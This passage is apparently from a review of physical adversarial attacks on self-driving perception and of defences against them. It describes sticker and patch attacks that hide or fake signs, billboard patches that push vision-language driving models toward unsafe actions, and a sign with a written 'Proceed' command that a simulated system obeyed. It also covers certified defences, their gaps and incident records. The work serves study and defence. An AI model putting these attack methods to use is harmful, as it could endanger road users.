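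Wang and colleagues applied the formulas to the RP2 sticker attack on YOLO v2, the detector RP2 was designed for. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign. The figures for an ordinary sign come from *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023). This earlier study had the same lead researcher and reports the same rates for RP2.

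| Distance | Ordinary sign missed | RP2 sign missed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 m | 0% | 41.8% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10.0% |
| 10–15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% |
| 15–20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 99.9% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% |
| Mean | 49.6% | 56.8% |

The mean for RP2 makes the attack look more effective than it is, because YOLO v2 misses an ordinary sign almost as often. It can't find any stop sign from more than 20 metres away, and the stickers made a difference only in the last 10 metres. Multiplying the six RP2 rates gives 0.65%, which is the SysHA value when each segment contains one stretch. The two farthest segments hardly affect this product, since their rates are close to 1.

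The published SysHA value for RP2 is 6.6%, averaged over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and storage times from 0.05 to 1 second. The formula alone gives an average of about 4.9% for these combinations. The published figure is probably higher because the researchers average the rates of neighbouring segments when one stretch covers several.

The values behind either average vary widely. For the same sticker, the formula gives 20% at 35 mph with a storage time of one second, but less than one in a billion at 25 mph with a storage time of a tenth of a second. The parked-car tests showed that one second is enough to store a sign, but they did not establish the minimum time.

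The choice of measure also changes how attacks compare. Wang and colleagues tested a hiding attack and an appearing attack by Zhao and colleagues, each on the detector it was made for. The hiding attack succeeded in 87.1% of frames, about three times the rate of the appearing attack. With memory included, the appearing attack does better, at 87.6% against 45.1% for the hiding attack. Nesting one pattern inside another, an idea from Zhao and colleagues, raised an appearing attack's per-frame success rate by 22%, but its SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

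### The same sticker in every stretch

Multiplying the rates is correct only if success in one stretch doesn't make success in the next more likely. This probably doesn't hold for a sticker, because the car sees the same print, with the same colour errors, in the same light and through the same camera. A detector that misses the sign at 20 metres is probably more likely to miss it at 15 metres too.

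At the opposite extreme, a sticker either works throughout a drive or doesn't work at all. If it works on half of all drives, hiding and appearing both succeed on half of them. Both measures then equal x, whatever the number of stretches.

A simple mixture models the cases in between. Suppose that on some drives all five stretches share one outcome, and on the rest each stretch has its own. The chance of success in any one stretch is still 0.5.

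| Drives with one shared outcome | Hiding | Appearing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 96.9% | 93.8 points |
| 50% | 26.6% | 73.4% | 46.9 points |
| 90% | 45.3% | 54.7% | 9.4 points |
| All | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

Wang and colleagues prove that SysAA can never be lower than SysHA when the rates are equal. This holds even without independence, because an attack that succeeds in every stretch has also succeeded in at least one. The size of the gap, however, depends on independence. Their figure of 93.8 points comes from the first row of the table, and nobody has measured which row describes a real car.

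The low result for RP2 is more certain than the gap. A hiding attack can't succeed more often over the whole approach than it does in its weakest stretch. With one stretch per segment, RP2's weakest is between 5 and 10 metres, where it succeeds 10.0% of the time. Correlation between segments could therefore raise its success rate over the whole approach from 0.65% to 10.0% at most, still far below the mean of 56.8%.

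In the tests on production cars, repeated runs never gave different results, which hints at strong correlation. If the stretches were independent and had middling rates, some runs would have differed. But rates close to 0% or 100% would also explain the consistent results, with or without correlation.

The formulas also assume that the chance of the car failing to store a sign in memory during a stretch equals the share of frames misread there. If one correct frame is enough to store the sign, a stretch with half its frames misread will almost always contain one, so hiding the sign is harder than SysHA implies, but it is easier if the car needs many correct frames in a row.

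### Too late to brake

Under SysHA, a hiding attack also fails if the car recognises the sign at any point before passing it. That criterion suits a car that only displays the sign on its dashboard, but a car that has to stop must recognise the sign while it still has room to brake, which is about 20 metres at 35 mph.

The attack by Jia and colleagues rarely hid the stop sign between 15 and 20 metres, so its chance of success depends heavily on whether the sign must stay hidden at that range. If each segment is treated as one stretch, the chance of hiding the sign in all six segments is less than 0.1%. The chance of hiding it in both segments beyond 20 metres, where the rates are 47.8% and 74.5%, is 36%. On most of the drives in that 36%, the dashboard would show the stop sign too late for the car to stop.

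Wang, Luo and colleagues had already simulated the whole chain from detection to braking, to find out whether published attacks would make a car run a stop sign. They printed full-size stop signs with the attack patterns from RP2, Zhao and colleagues, and Jia and colleagues. They filmed the signs at the roadside with a phone from 45 metres down to 4 metres, in nine segments of at least 400 frames each. They ran four detectors on the films and recorded how often each missed the sign at each distance.

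The researchers ran the drives in SVL, a driving simulator, on a map of San Francisco at noon on a sunny day. The simulator supplied the stop sign's position directly, so the car did not have to find the sign in an image. The researchers' program passed this position on or dropped it at random, at the rate measured for that distance. The remaining detections went to an object tracker, then to a planner from Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, and finally to the program that controls the car. That program's speed control came from OpenPilot, a driver assistance system. The researchers drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs for each case, and counted a violation whenever the car crossed the stop line.

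The car always stopped, so there were no violations. Depending on the attack and the detector, the altered signs went undetected in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames. The 71.2% is for RP2, but an ordinary sign would go undetected in 66.4% by the same count. The tracker had always picked up the sign before the car reached its braking distance, which is about 15 metres at 30 mph. YOLO v3 still detected the sign altered by Zhao and colleagues in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

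Dropping detections at random also assumes that frames are misread independently. Apollo's tracker starts to follow an object after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row. If each frame has an independent 50% chance of being misread, the chance that any given six frames are all misread is only 1.6%. Real misses and real detections probably both come in longer runs, so the assumption could make the attacks look weaker or stronger than they are.

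### Attacks designed around the car's motion

Wang, Luo and colleagues then made two changes to the attacks, which they call SysAdv.

Earlier attacks trained equally on all sign sizes within a range, whereas SysAdv trains on each size in proportion to the number of frames that show it as the car approaches. A sign's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so it grows slowly while the car is far away and quickly as the car gets close. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign is about s pixels wide is proportional to 1/s², so a camera records about four times as many frames with the sign 50 pixels wide as with it 100 pixels wide.

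They also limited the range of distances. The upper limit is the farthest distance at which the detector can find an ordinary sign, and the lower limit is the braking distance. A pattern that doesn't have to work at 5 metres can work better at 25 metres.

The table gives the share of runs in which the car crossed the stop line. It covers only the speeds at which the car always stopped for an ordinary sign.

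| Attack and detector | Speed | Original attack | Realistic sizes only | Limited range only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Jia and colleagues, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Jia and colleagues, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Jia and colleagues, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Jia and colleagues, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
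| Jia and colleagues, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

With both changes, the car ran the sign in 72% of runs on average. The 10% also required an extra term that makes the pattern smoother. Faster cars were easier to fool because they have to recognise the sign from farther away, where patterns work best. The share of misread frames rose much less than the violation rate. For the attack on YOLO v5, misread frames rose from 41.0% to 62.3%, while violations at 35 mph rose from zero to ten out of ten runs.

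The zero result for the original attacks does not hold under all settings. When the researchers varied the tracker's settings and the strength of braking, the original attack on YOLO v5 made the car run the sign in 18% of runs at 35 mph, and the improved one in 98%. An existing attack on pedestrian detection, a printed T-shirt, led to collisions in about 47% of runs, and in 82% after the researchers improved it.

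These conditions favour an attacker, because each pattern was computed with full knowledge of the detector in the simulated car, and transfer attacks on real cars have mostly failed. The simulated car also had only a tracker and no spatial memorisation, which would probably reduce the violations. Spatial memorisation wouldn't help against a false stop sign, such as the DiffSign posters of Ma and colleagues, which stopped a simulated car in every run.

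### Patches beside the road

In some newer driving systems, a vision-language model receives the camera image, describes the scene in words and recommends an action, without a separate sign detector. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested patches on three such systems (Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD) in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026). They ran the tests in CARLA, the simulator that Ma and colleagues used.

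The patches were in advertising spaces, not on road signs. One, a metre square, was in the advertising panel of a bus shelter and was meant to make the model recommend accelerating as the car drove at 30 km/h towards a pedestrian on a crossing. The other, 2 metres by 1 metre, was on a billboard beside a motorway and was meant to make the model recommend turning right, into the concrete barrier next to the car, at 85 km/h.

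The researchers computed the patches without using the models' gradients. Their program makes two versions of a patch, one with a little random noise added and one with the same noise subtracted, and checks which brings the model's answer closer in meaning to a chosen sentence, such as one saying that the road is clear. It averages the results for 20 random patterns of noise and adjusts the patch accordingly. Each patch took about 6,000 queries, so an attacker would still need a copy of the model or access to one.

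With a patch in view, the models recommended the unsafe action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without one. Dolphins mentioned the pedestrian in 92.3% of frames without the patch and 21.2% with it. The study doesn't report a test with an ordinary advertisement in the same place, so any large, unfamiliar picture might cause some of the effect.

The errors came in long runs. The researchers sampled a frame every half second, 8 to 12 per drive, and the longest run of unsafe recommendations averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames. If ten frames failed independently, each with a probability of 75%, the longest run would average about five. The longer runs are some evidence against independence, though part of the clustering arises because the patches worked best at medium distances. The motorway figures are hard to reconcile with the set-up. The patch comes into view at about 80 metres,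 and a car at a steady 85 km/h covers that distance in 3.4 seconds. That is enough time for seven frames, but the average run for LeapVAD was 7.8.

The same team studied transfer in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025). Patches computed on one model succeeded in 71.7% to 85.7% of cases on that model and 58.3% to 74.3% on the other two. The researchers divide the second rate by the first and report transfer rates of 73% to 92% across the two scenes, but they don't always use the same denominator. By their own definition, the patch made for LeapVAD has a transfer rate of just over 100% on OmniDrive, not the 85% and 87% they give. Either way, these patches transfer much better than most printed stop signs, perhaps because the models have similar image-processing parts, to which the researchers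 attribute most of the vulnerability.

Both studies measure recommendations and do not report on crashes. A model that recommends accelerating for three seconds in front of a pedestrian would be dangerous if nothing else controlled the brakes, but the figures don't show how often a car would have hit anyone.

*Off the Rails* (2026) counted collisions for four planners that turn sensor data directly into a path, using recorded drives from the NAVSIM benchmark. On one drive, the patch counted as 100% successful against all four planners. The collision rate rose from 16.7% to 33.3% for two of them and from 8.3% to 25.0% for a third. These percentages are all multiples of one twelfth, so each increase may represent only two more collisions. A patch with a random texture also scored 100% against one planner without changing its collision rate. Across all the drives, the share of cases in which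 one planner, DiffusionDrive, came dangerously close to a collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8% with the optimised patch.

### What the simulated cars lack

None of these calculations and simulations includes a driver who could brake or a map to check the camera against. In the SVL drives, the detector was the car's only source of information about the stop sign.

The three vision-language models also had no sensor other than a single forward-facing camera. Wang, Luo and colleagues suggest checking the camera against lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, though they note that earlier researchers have fooled both sensors at once. Lidar would help more with a hidden pedestrian than with a hidden speed limit, because it detects shapes much better than print.

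Manufacturers don't publish their rules for how many frames a car needs before it accepts a sign, how long it keeps a sign that has disappeared, and how hard it brakes for one it recognises late. These rules are the hardest inputs to supply. In the SVL drives, changing only the tracker's settings and the braking strength raised the original attack's success rate on YOLO v5 from 0% to 50% of runs.

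## Defences that are proved and defences that are only tested

A manufacturer can make the sign-reading network harder to fool, or add checks so that the car doesn't depend on the network alone. Most research is on the first approach.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training is the most widely used defence, according to MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*. For each batch of training images, the program attacks the current network, then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the altered images their correct labels. It looks for the weights θ that

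minimise E[ max J(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no number in δ is larger than ε

J is the loss, y the correct label and E the mean over the training images. The maximum represents the attacker's search for the worst change δ within the limit ε. A ten-step attack needs ten gradients, and updating the weights needs one more, so training takes about eleven times as long as ordinary training.

The defence also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, by an average of 7.6 percentage points in Bunzel's comparison of CIFAR-10 networks. One likely reason is that training a network to ignore faint patterns also stops it from using the ones that help it classify these pictures.

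The training prepares a network only for changes within ε, which for CIFAR-10 is usually 8/255, or 0.031. A black sticker on a white area changes the pixels it covers by about 30 times that limit. Two invented networks show why the limit matters. Both take images of 3,072 numbers, and in both the slopes of the "stop" logit add up to 37.5. In one network, the slopes are spread evenly over the image. The other depends only on a 5-by-5-pixel square, which holds 75 numbers with a slope of 0.5 each. The table shows how far an attacker can lower the logit.

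| Change to the image | Slopes spread evenly | Slopes all in one square |
|---|---|---|
| Every number changes by 0.031 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| The 75 numbers under a patch change by 0.5 | 0.5 | 18.8 |

Small changes to the whole image affect both networks equally, so training against them does not favour the safer network. Road signs favour the less safe one, because a sign's meaning often depends on a few digits in the middle.

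Experiments on signs support this. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* used a LISA classifier and found that ordinary adversarial training gave little protection against stickers on stop signs. Training on images partly covered by an optimised rectangle worked much better. Ordinary adversarial training can still help somewhat, as it did against targeted patches in the ImageNet-Patch tests.

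### Band voting

Tests like these show which attacks a defence has withstood so far, but a new attack may still defeat it. For example, Levine and Feizi (2020) report in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* that the best practical defence against patches on ImageNet had seemed strong until other researchers designed an attack for it and reduced its accuracy to 14%. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the output.

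Levine and Feizi obtain their proof by showing the classifier only part of the image at a time. For a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, the classifier sees one vertical band 4 pixels wide, and the remaining pixels are set to a special value that differs from every real colour. The band starts at each of the 32 columns in turn, wrapping around at the right-hand edge, so the classifier votes 32 times, and the label with the most votes is the final prediction.

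A patch can affect only the votes of the bands it touches. A patch 5 pixels wide that covers columns 10 to 14 touches eight bands, the first starting at column 7 and the last at column 14. In general, a patch m pixels wide touches m + s − 1 bands of width s. The proof assumes the worst case, in which the patch moves all eight votes from the correct label to its closest rival.

| Vote on the clean image | Vote after the patch moves 8 | Result |
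|---|---|---|
| 25 to 7 | 17 to 15 | Proved safe |
| 24 to 8 | 16 to 16 | Proved safe only if the correct label wins ties |
| 23 to 9 | 15 to 17 | Not proved safe |

Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the class with the lower number. The correct class is therefore guaranteed to win if it leads by at least 2(m + s − 1) votes, or one more if its rival has a lower number. The guarantee holds whatever the patch contains and however much the attacker knows about the network. An image without this lead may still be safe, since there may be no patch that moves every vote it can affect.

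For each band, the classifier votes for every label whose score passes a threshold, and for none if no score does. The threshold matters for handwritten digits because many bands are completely black. On MNIST validation images, it raised the best certified accuracy (the share of images labelled correctly with a proof) from 22.2% to 53.2%. Wider bands contain more of the picture, but more of them touch the patch. On MNIST, certified accuracy fell from 53.2% with bands 2 pixels wide to 8.2% with bands 9 pixels wide.

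On CIFAR-10, the method certified 57.6% of test images against any patch of 5 by 5 pixels, which covers 2.4% of the image. Its ordinary accuracy was 83.8%. On ImageNet, with patches of 42 by 42 pixels, it certified 13.9% and its ordinary accuracy was 44.6%.

The guarantee does not cover small changes to the whole image, because those reach all 32 bands. It also does not cover a patch larger than the assumed size. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) argues that assumptions about patch size and placement do not always hold in practice.

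### Double masking

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) covers part of the picture and leaves the rest visible, so an ordinary classifier can still recognise most objects. It uses 36 square masks in a six-by-six grid, which overlap enough that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. For a patch 32 pixels wide on an image 224 pixels wide, the paper's formula gives masks 64 pixels wide.

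The program first classifies the image under each of 36 masks. If all 36 labels match, it returns that label. Suppose a patched stop sign is labelled "yield" under 34 masks and "stop" under the two that cover the patch. Because the patch's location is unknown, the program takes each mask that gave a minority label and adds each of the 36 masks in turn as a second one. When the first mask covers the patch, the label stays "stop" every time, and the program returns "stop". If no minority label stays the same under every second mask, the program returns the majority label.

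The proof needs one condition, which is that the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, that means 666 checks, including those that use the same mask twice. If the image passes, none of the program's three ways of returning a label can produce an error:

- If all the first answers agree, they include the answer under the mask that covers the patch. That answer is correct, so they all are.
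- If the program returns a dissenting answer, that answer stayed the same under every second mask. One of those masks covered the patch and gave the correct label, so the dissenting answer is correct.
- If the program returned a wrong majority label, the correct answer from the mask that covers the patch would have been among the dissenters. It would have stayed the same under every second mask, so the program would already have returned it.

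Xiang and colleagues used a vision transformer as the classifier and certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the picture. Accuracy on unpatched images was 83.9%, less than one percentage point below that of the undefended network. The certified share falls for larger or less regular patches.

| Patches that the proof covers | Certified accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| One square, 2% of the image | 62.1% |
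| One square, 8% | 46.1% |
| One square, 25% | 20.5% |
| One rectangle of any shape, up to 1% | 49.8% |
| Two squares, 1% each | 45.8% |

The last two figures come from only 500 images. The program certified 68.2% of those images against a single 1% square and 63.2% against a single 2% square.

The method took 672 milliseconds per image, during which a car at 25 mph travels 7.5 metres. A camera running at 30 frames a second takes a new picture every 33 milliseconds. Using fewer masks cut the time to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%. Xiang and colleagues suggest checking only some of the frames or running several processors in parallel.

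*PatchDEMUX* (2025) still describes PatchCleanser as the state of the art for classifiers that give one label. Later that year, *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet for a 2% patch, which appears to be the highest reported. It uses a single round of masking, with the masks arranged so that exactly six cover any given patch. If the predictions on the masked images disagree, it returns the label that appears exactly six times, or the most frequent label if none does.

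This rule seems to have a gap. A seventh mask might cover most of the patch, so that the classifier gives the correct label there too. The correct label would then appear seven times, and the program could return the most frequent label, which may be the attacker's. The four theorems in the paper's main text concern the number of masks needed to cover every patch position and do not address this case. The claimed gain in speed is also doubtful. For a 2% patch, the paper's formula gives at least 1,176 masks, each requiring a run of the classifier, while PatchCleanser needs 36 runs when the first answers agree and at most 666 otherwise. Until someone settles these points, PatchCleanser's 62.1% is the safer figure.

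A car can't use either percentage to decide whether to trust the sign in front of it, because researchers compute certificates on clean test images with known labels. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that existing masking methods can't certify an image once a patch has fooled the classifier. These methods require every masked version to get the same label as the unmasked image, but the mask that covers the patch restores the original label. The paper's own method uses up to four masks at once to certify patched images as well. On ImageNet, it achieved 35.1% by this stricter measure for patches 16 pixels wide.

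A program that only has to raise an alarm is easier to certify. Xiang and colleagues tested one such method, Minority Reports, which reached 74.3% on ImageNet for a 2% patch. But an attacker can make it raise the alarm constantly. That might be tolerable in a car with a driver, but a driverless car would still have to decide what to do.

### Certificates for road signs

Masks are a particular problem on road signs because one mask can hide the digits or symbol that distinguishes a sign from similar ones. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, ran PatchCleanser on 2,000 test images from GTSRB, the German sign collection. With a small network and ordinary training, a mask at the border caused errors on about 3% of signs, but each of the four central masks caused errors on 50–59%. PatchCleanser certified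 none of the 651 speed limit signs.

They kept the defence and changed only the training. Their program puts two of the defence's own masks on every training image, and half the time it picks one of them from near the centre. The table gives results for a larger network, ResNet-50, with patches covering 2.4% of the image.

| Accuracy on GTSRB | Ordinary training | Training with masks |
|---|---|---|
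| Unaltered signs, without the defence | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Unaltered signs, with the defence | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Certified against any such patch | 4.8% | 60.0% |
| Signs with an optimised patch, without the defence | 76.6% | 80.7% |
| Signs with an optimised patch, with the defence | 74.6% | 85.7% |

With ordinary training, the defence made the network slightly worse under attack. With the new training, accuracy against the best possible patch must lie between 60.0%, the proven minimum, and 85.7%, the defence's accuracy against one attack. That attack targeted the undefended network, so an attack designed for the defence would probably bring accuracy below 85.7%. Saxena and colleagues trained each network only once and tested only digital patches. They give no separate certified figure for speed-limit signs after the new training, and no training can recover digits that a mask has completely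 hidden.

The certified patches are also much smaller than many published stickers. In a picture cropped tightly to a stop sign 76 centimetres wide, a patch covering 2.4% of the picture is a square with sides of about 12 centimetres. A short piece of tape, like McAfee's, might be within that limit. The two printed bars that MohajerAnsari and colleagues put on a speed limit sign covered about 19% of its surface, eight times the 2.4% limit. The posters that worked best against detectors covered the whole sign.

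Band voting can't certify any image against an attack covering 19% of it. On an image 32 pixels wide, a single square of that size would be about 14 pixels across and touch 17 of the 32 bands, enough to overturn even a unanimous vote. PatchCleanser can still certify some images at that size, but two separate bars require many more combinations of masks. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) also uses a patch covering only 2% of the image for GTSRB, following earlier work.

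All these proofs are for classifiers, so they don't cover a sticker that stops a detector from finding the sign.

### Training with descriptions of signs

MohajerAnsari and colleagues propose LAMDA, an unproved defence that adds no computation once the network is in the car. It uses written descriptions to teach the network what each sign looks like. A vision-language model writes a sentence about the shape, colours and symbols of each type of sign. Another network, OpenCLIP's text encoder, turns these descriptions and the names of the signs into lists of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

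During training, a small extra network converts the features of each picture into a list of numbers of the same kind. The program then minimises

L = L_CE + λ · L_align + μ · L_proto

L_CE is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. L_align is low when the picture's numbers are close to those for the description of the correct sign and far from those for the other descriptions. L_proto uses the names to give partial credit to related signs, so that "speed limit 30" counts as closer to "speed limit 50" than to "no entry". Setting both weights, λ and μ, to 1 gave the best results. After training, the researchers discard the texts and the extra network.

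LAMDA was tested on GTSRB and LISA with four network designs and three attacks. One attack casts shadows on the sign, one shines light on it, and the third, RP2 by Eykholt and colleagues, puts printed stickers on it. The table shows accuracy against RP2 with and without LAMDA, and the accuracy gains against the other two attacks in percentage points.

| Collection and network | RP2, without LAMDA | RP2, with LAMDA | Gain, shadows | Gain, light |
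|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 50.4% | 54.8% | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-34 | 55.3% | 60.4% | 9.3 | 2.3 |
| GTSRB, Swin-T | 66.9% | 69.1% | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| GTSRB, ViT-B/16 | 58.9% | 60.8% | 8.2 | 4.3 |
| LISA, ResNet-18 | 51.5% | 55.1% | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| LISA, ResNet-34 | 56.8% | 64.6% | 6.5 | 13.2 |
| LISA, Swin-T | 53.0% | 55.1% | 4.5 | 11.3 |
| LISA, ViT-B/16 | 43.6% | 46.5% | 10.2 | 1.5 |

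The gain averages 3.7 points against printed patches and 7.4 points against shadows. Even with LAMDA, the networks misread 31% to 54% of the signs with RP2 patches.

Only one of the ten methods compared, LAMDA, helped against every attack on every network. The other nine included blurring the picture, compressing it and adding random noise. The researchers left out adversarial training because they trained every method on clean images only. Simple filters did better than LAMDA against RP2 on three of the four GTSRB networks. JPEG compression, for instance, gained 8.7 points on ResNet-18, but it lost 11.8 points against shadows on the same network and 9.0 points against RP2 on Swin-T.

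The meaning of the texts seems to matter. When the researchers replaced them with irrelevant ones, ResNet-18's accuracy on shadowed GTSRB signs fell by 6.4 points instead of rising by 12.5. With LAMDA, all four networks scored 99.99% on unaltered GTSRB signs, compared with 96.0% to 99.5% without it. Such uniform, near-perfect scores are unusual and need checking, since they may reflect how the researchers divided or processed the data.

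They also attached the two printed bars to a real "speed limit 35" sign and photographed it from four distances between 0.8 and 4.6 metres. The four networks gave the correct label in 6 of 16 cases with ordinary training and in 12 with LAMDA. The difference is large, but it comes from one sign at close range.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues did not adapt any of these attacks to the defence. They computed the digital examples on two fixed classifiers and tested the same examples on every network, so the results show how well LAMDA resists transfer attacks. This test is relevant because roadside attackers usually depend on transfer. But someone who obtained the defended network could compute a patch directly on it, and nothing in LAMDA hides the gradients or limits the effect of a patch. They leave testing this kind of attack to future work. Defensive distillation and the defences with obfuscated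 gradients had also looked strong until other researchers designed attacks specifically for them.

### Checks outside the network

A car can compare several readings of a sign before it accepts one. This strengthens the defence against one kind of attack but weakens it against the other. In the earlier example, the car approaches the sign in five stretches, and the attack has an independent 50% chance of fooling the detector in each. The table shows how the attack's success rate depends on how many stretches must contain a reading of the sign before the car accepts it.

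| Readings required | Hiding attack succeeds | Appearing attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 3% | 97% |
| 2 of 5 | 19% | 81% |
| 3 of 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 of 5 | 81% | 19% |
| 5 of 5 | 97% | 3% |

A car with spatial memorisation resembles the first row, and the majority vote that Lu and colleagues had in mind corresponds to the middle row. The stretches are probably not independent for a real sticker, so the choice of rule would matter less than it does in the table. A manufacturer could also choose a different rule for each sign, such as accepting a stop sign after one reading but requiring several for a sudden drop in the speed limit.

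Map data can help against both hiding and appearing attacks. Against a hiding attack, an up-to-date map supplies the sign that the camera missed. Against an appearing attack, the car would have to reject every sign that the map doesn't contain, including real temporary signs, such as those at roadworks. European rules give speed limit signs precedence over maps, which limits how far manufacturers can let a map overrule a sign. A milder check would use only the type of road. Ma and colleagues warn that a false 5 km/h sign on a motorway could make a self-driving car brake suddenly and cause a rear-end collision, but a map that identifies the road as a motorway would be enough to show that such a limit is implausible.

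A second sensor helps only if the same pattern doesn't fool it too. Another camera with a similar network offers little protection against a pattern that transfers well. In a hiding attack, lidar could still pick out the octagon of a stop sign under a printed pattern, but it would be little help with a speed-limit sign. It could also help against appearing attacks by showing that a supposed sign is part of a large billboard or moves with the traffic. Ma and colleagues mention the backs of vehicles and pedestrians' clothes as possible places for a false sign. A rule that rejects moving signs would need exceptions, such as for the stop signs that fold out from American school buses.

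Inspecting road signs works mainly against hiding attacks, because those put a pattern on a real sign. Ma and colleagues say that routine inspections easily find such stickers, though by then a sticker may already have caused a car to miss the sign. An inspector could mistake RP2's imitation graffiti for ordinary vandalism, but cleaning the sign would stop the attack either way. An appearing attack doesn't need a road sign. Its pattern can be on a billboard or a van, where a road inspector has no reason to look, and Ma and colleagues argue that a picture resembling a logo or street art doesn't violate traffic regulations.

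## Incident records and legal requirements

As of late 2026, there appears to be no public record of a deliberate attack of this kind on a car in ordinary traffic. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, contains IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017), but that article is about research.

More recent news stories also describe experiments. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, reports on signs bearing written commands, such as "Proceed", that target driving systems using a vision-language model. In simulation, one such system followed the command and drove towards a crosswalk with pedestrians on it. The sign worked with yellow letters on a darker green but not with black letters on neon green. According to TechRadar's *Road markers are a new target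 for hackers*, all the tests took place in simulated or controlled settings.

Some announcements overstate the evidence for the danger. UC Irvine (2025) said that attacks like those tested by Wang and colleagues can cause speeding and unintended emergency braking, but the tests recorded only what the cars displayed.

### Why an attack might leave no trace

An attack enters the record only if somebody notices the misreading, suspects the sign and reports it. A driver who sees a wrong number on the dashboard for a few seconds has little reason to suspect the sign or report it. The sign may not help an investigator either. *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2024) studies leaves stuck to a sign as an attack on the research classifier LISA-CNN, varying their size, colour and rotation. If such a leaf fooled a car, nobody could easily tell whether someone had put it there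 or it had landed there by chance.

European cars also keep few records of such events. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) shows the driver the speed limit and either warns a driver who exceeds it or tries to keep the car within it. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), ISA must not continuously record, keep or transmit data about particular cases of speeding, beyond what the function itself or other vehicle approval rules require. Manufacturers must report how much of the time drivers leave the system on and how often they override it, but those averages would not reveal a single altered sign.

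The lack of reported attacks does not show that none have happened. If each attack independently had a 1% chance of being recognised and reported, the probability of having no reports would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, after 50 attacks and about 5% after 300. The true reporting rate is unknown, and it would be higher for attacks that caused crashes. The lack of reports is therefore better evidence against a long series of crashes than against occasional harmless attempts.

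Incident records may be weak evidence about driverless cars, because there have been few such cars to attack. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* cites an estimate that private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States together reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025. Their operators can examine sensor recordings after an incident but publish few of them.

### How often cars get the limit wrong without an attacker

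Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, drove three cars for about 4,500 miles and compared the speed limits they displayed with the real ones. It calculated accuracy as a share of the distance driven, as the EU rules do, and as a share of the places where the limit changed. Auto Express's *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives the results for each car.

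| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |

The two measures differ because a short zone counts as a full change of limit but covers little distance. On a 100-mile route with 20 changes of limit, a car that shows the wrong limit through two half-mile villages is correct for 99% of the distance but at only 90% of the changes.

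Over 1,000 speed-limit changes, the BMW would be wrong about 97 times and the MG about 257 times. An error caused by one sabotaged sign would be very hard to find among so many ordinary ones. In an empty car park, by contrast, the four cars Wang and colleagues tested recognised every unaltered sign, so such tests leave out most of what goes wrong on real roads.

ISA can combine the camera with map data, so these figures don't measure how often the camera misread signs, although the headline in Auto Express suggests that they do. Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, Yousif Al-Ani, partly blamed the Tesla's errors on poorer maps in the countryside and said that the car also had trouble with LED signs. The Tesla's errors were usually 10 mph, while the BMW made fewer but larger errors.

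All three cars sometimes displayed limits that do not exist on British roads, such as 5 mph and 100 mph. Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, reports Thatcham's warning that such readings can make a car brake or accelerate harshly if its cruise control follows them. Al-Ani wants manufacturers to filter out limits that a country doesn't use. This would also stop some false signs, but not every extreme reading. A toll road in Texas has a limit of 85 mph, so a US-wide filter would have let through the 85 mph reading that McAfee produced with tape.

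A manufacturer's warnings cover some of the weaknesses that attackers exploit. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* lists dirty or partly hidden signs, signs with non-standard text or pictures, and signs attached to other vehicles. Yan, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Experimental Study on the Performance of Motor Vehicles' Intelligent Speed Assist System*, tested one car that met the EU requirements and found that it recognised signs later at higher speeds.

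Drivers mostly respond to these errors by switching the system off, according to Thatcham. That protects them from a false limit, whether or not an attacker caused it, but they also lose the correct warnings.

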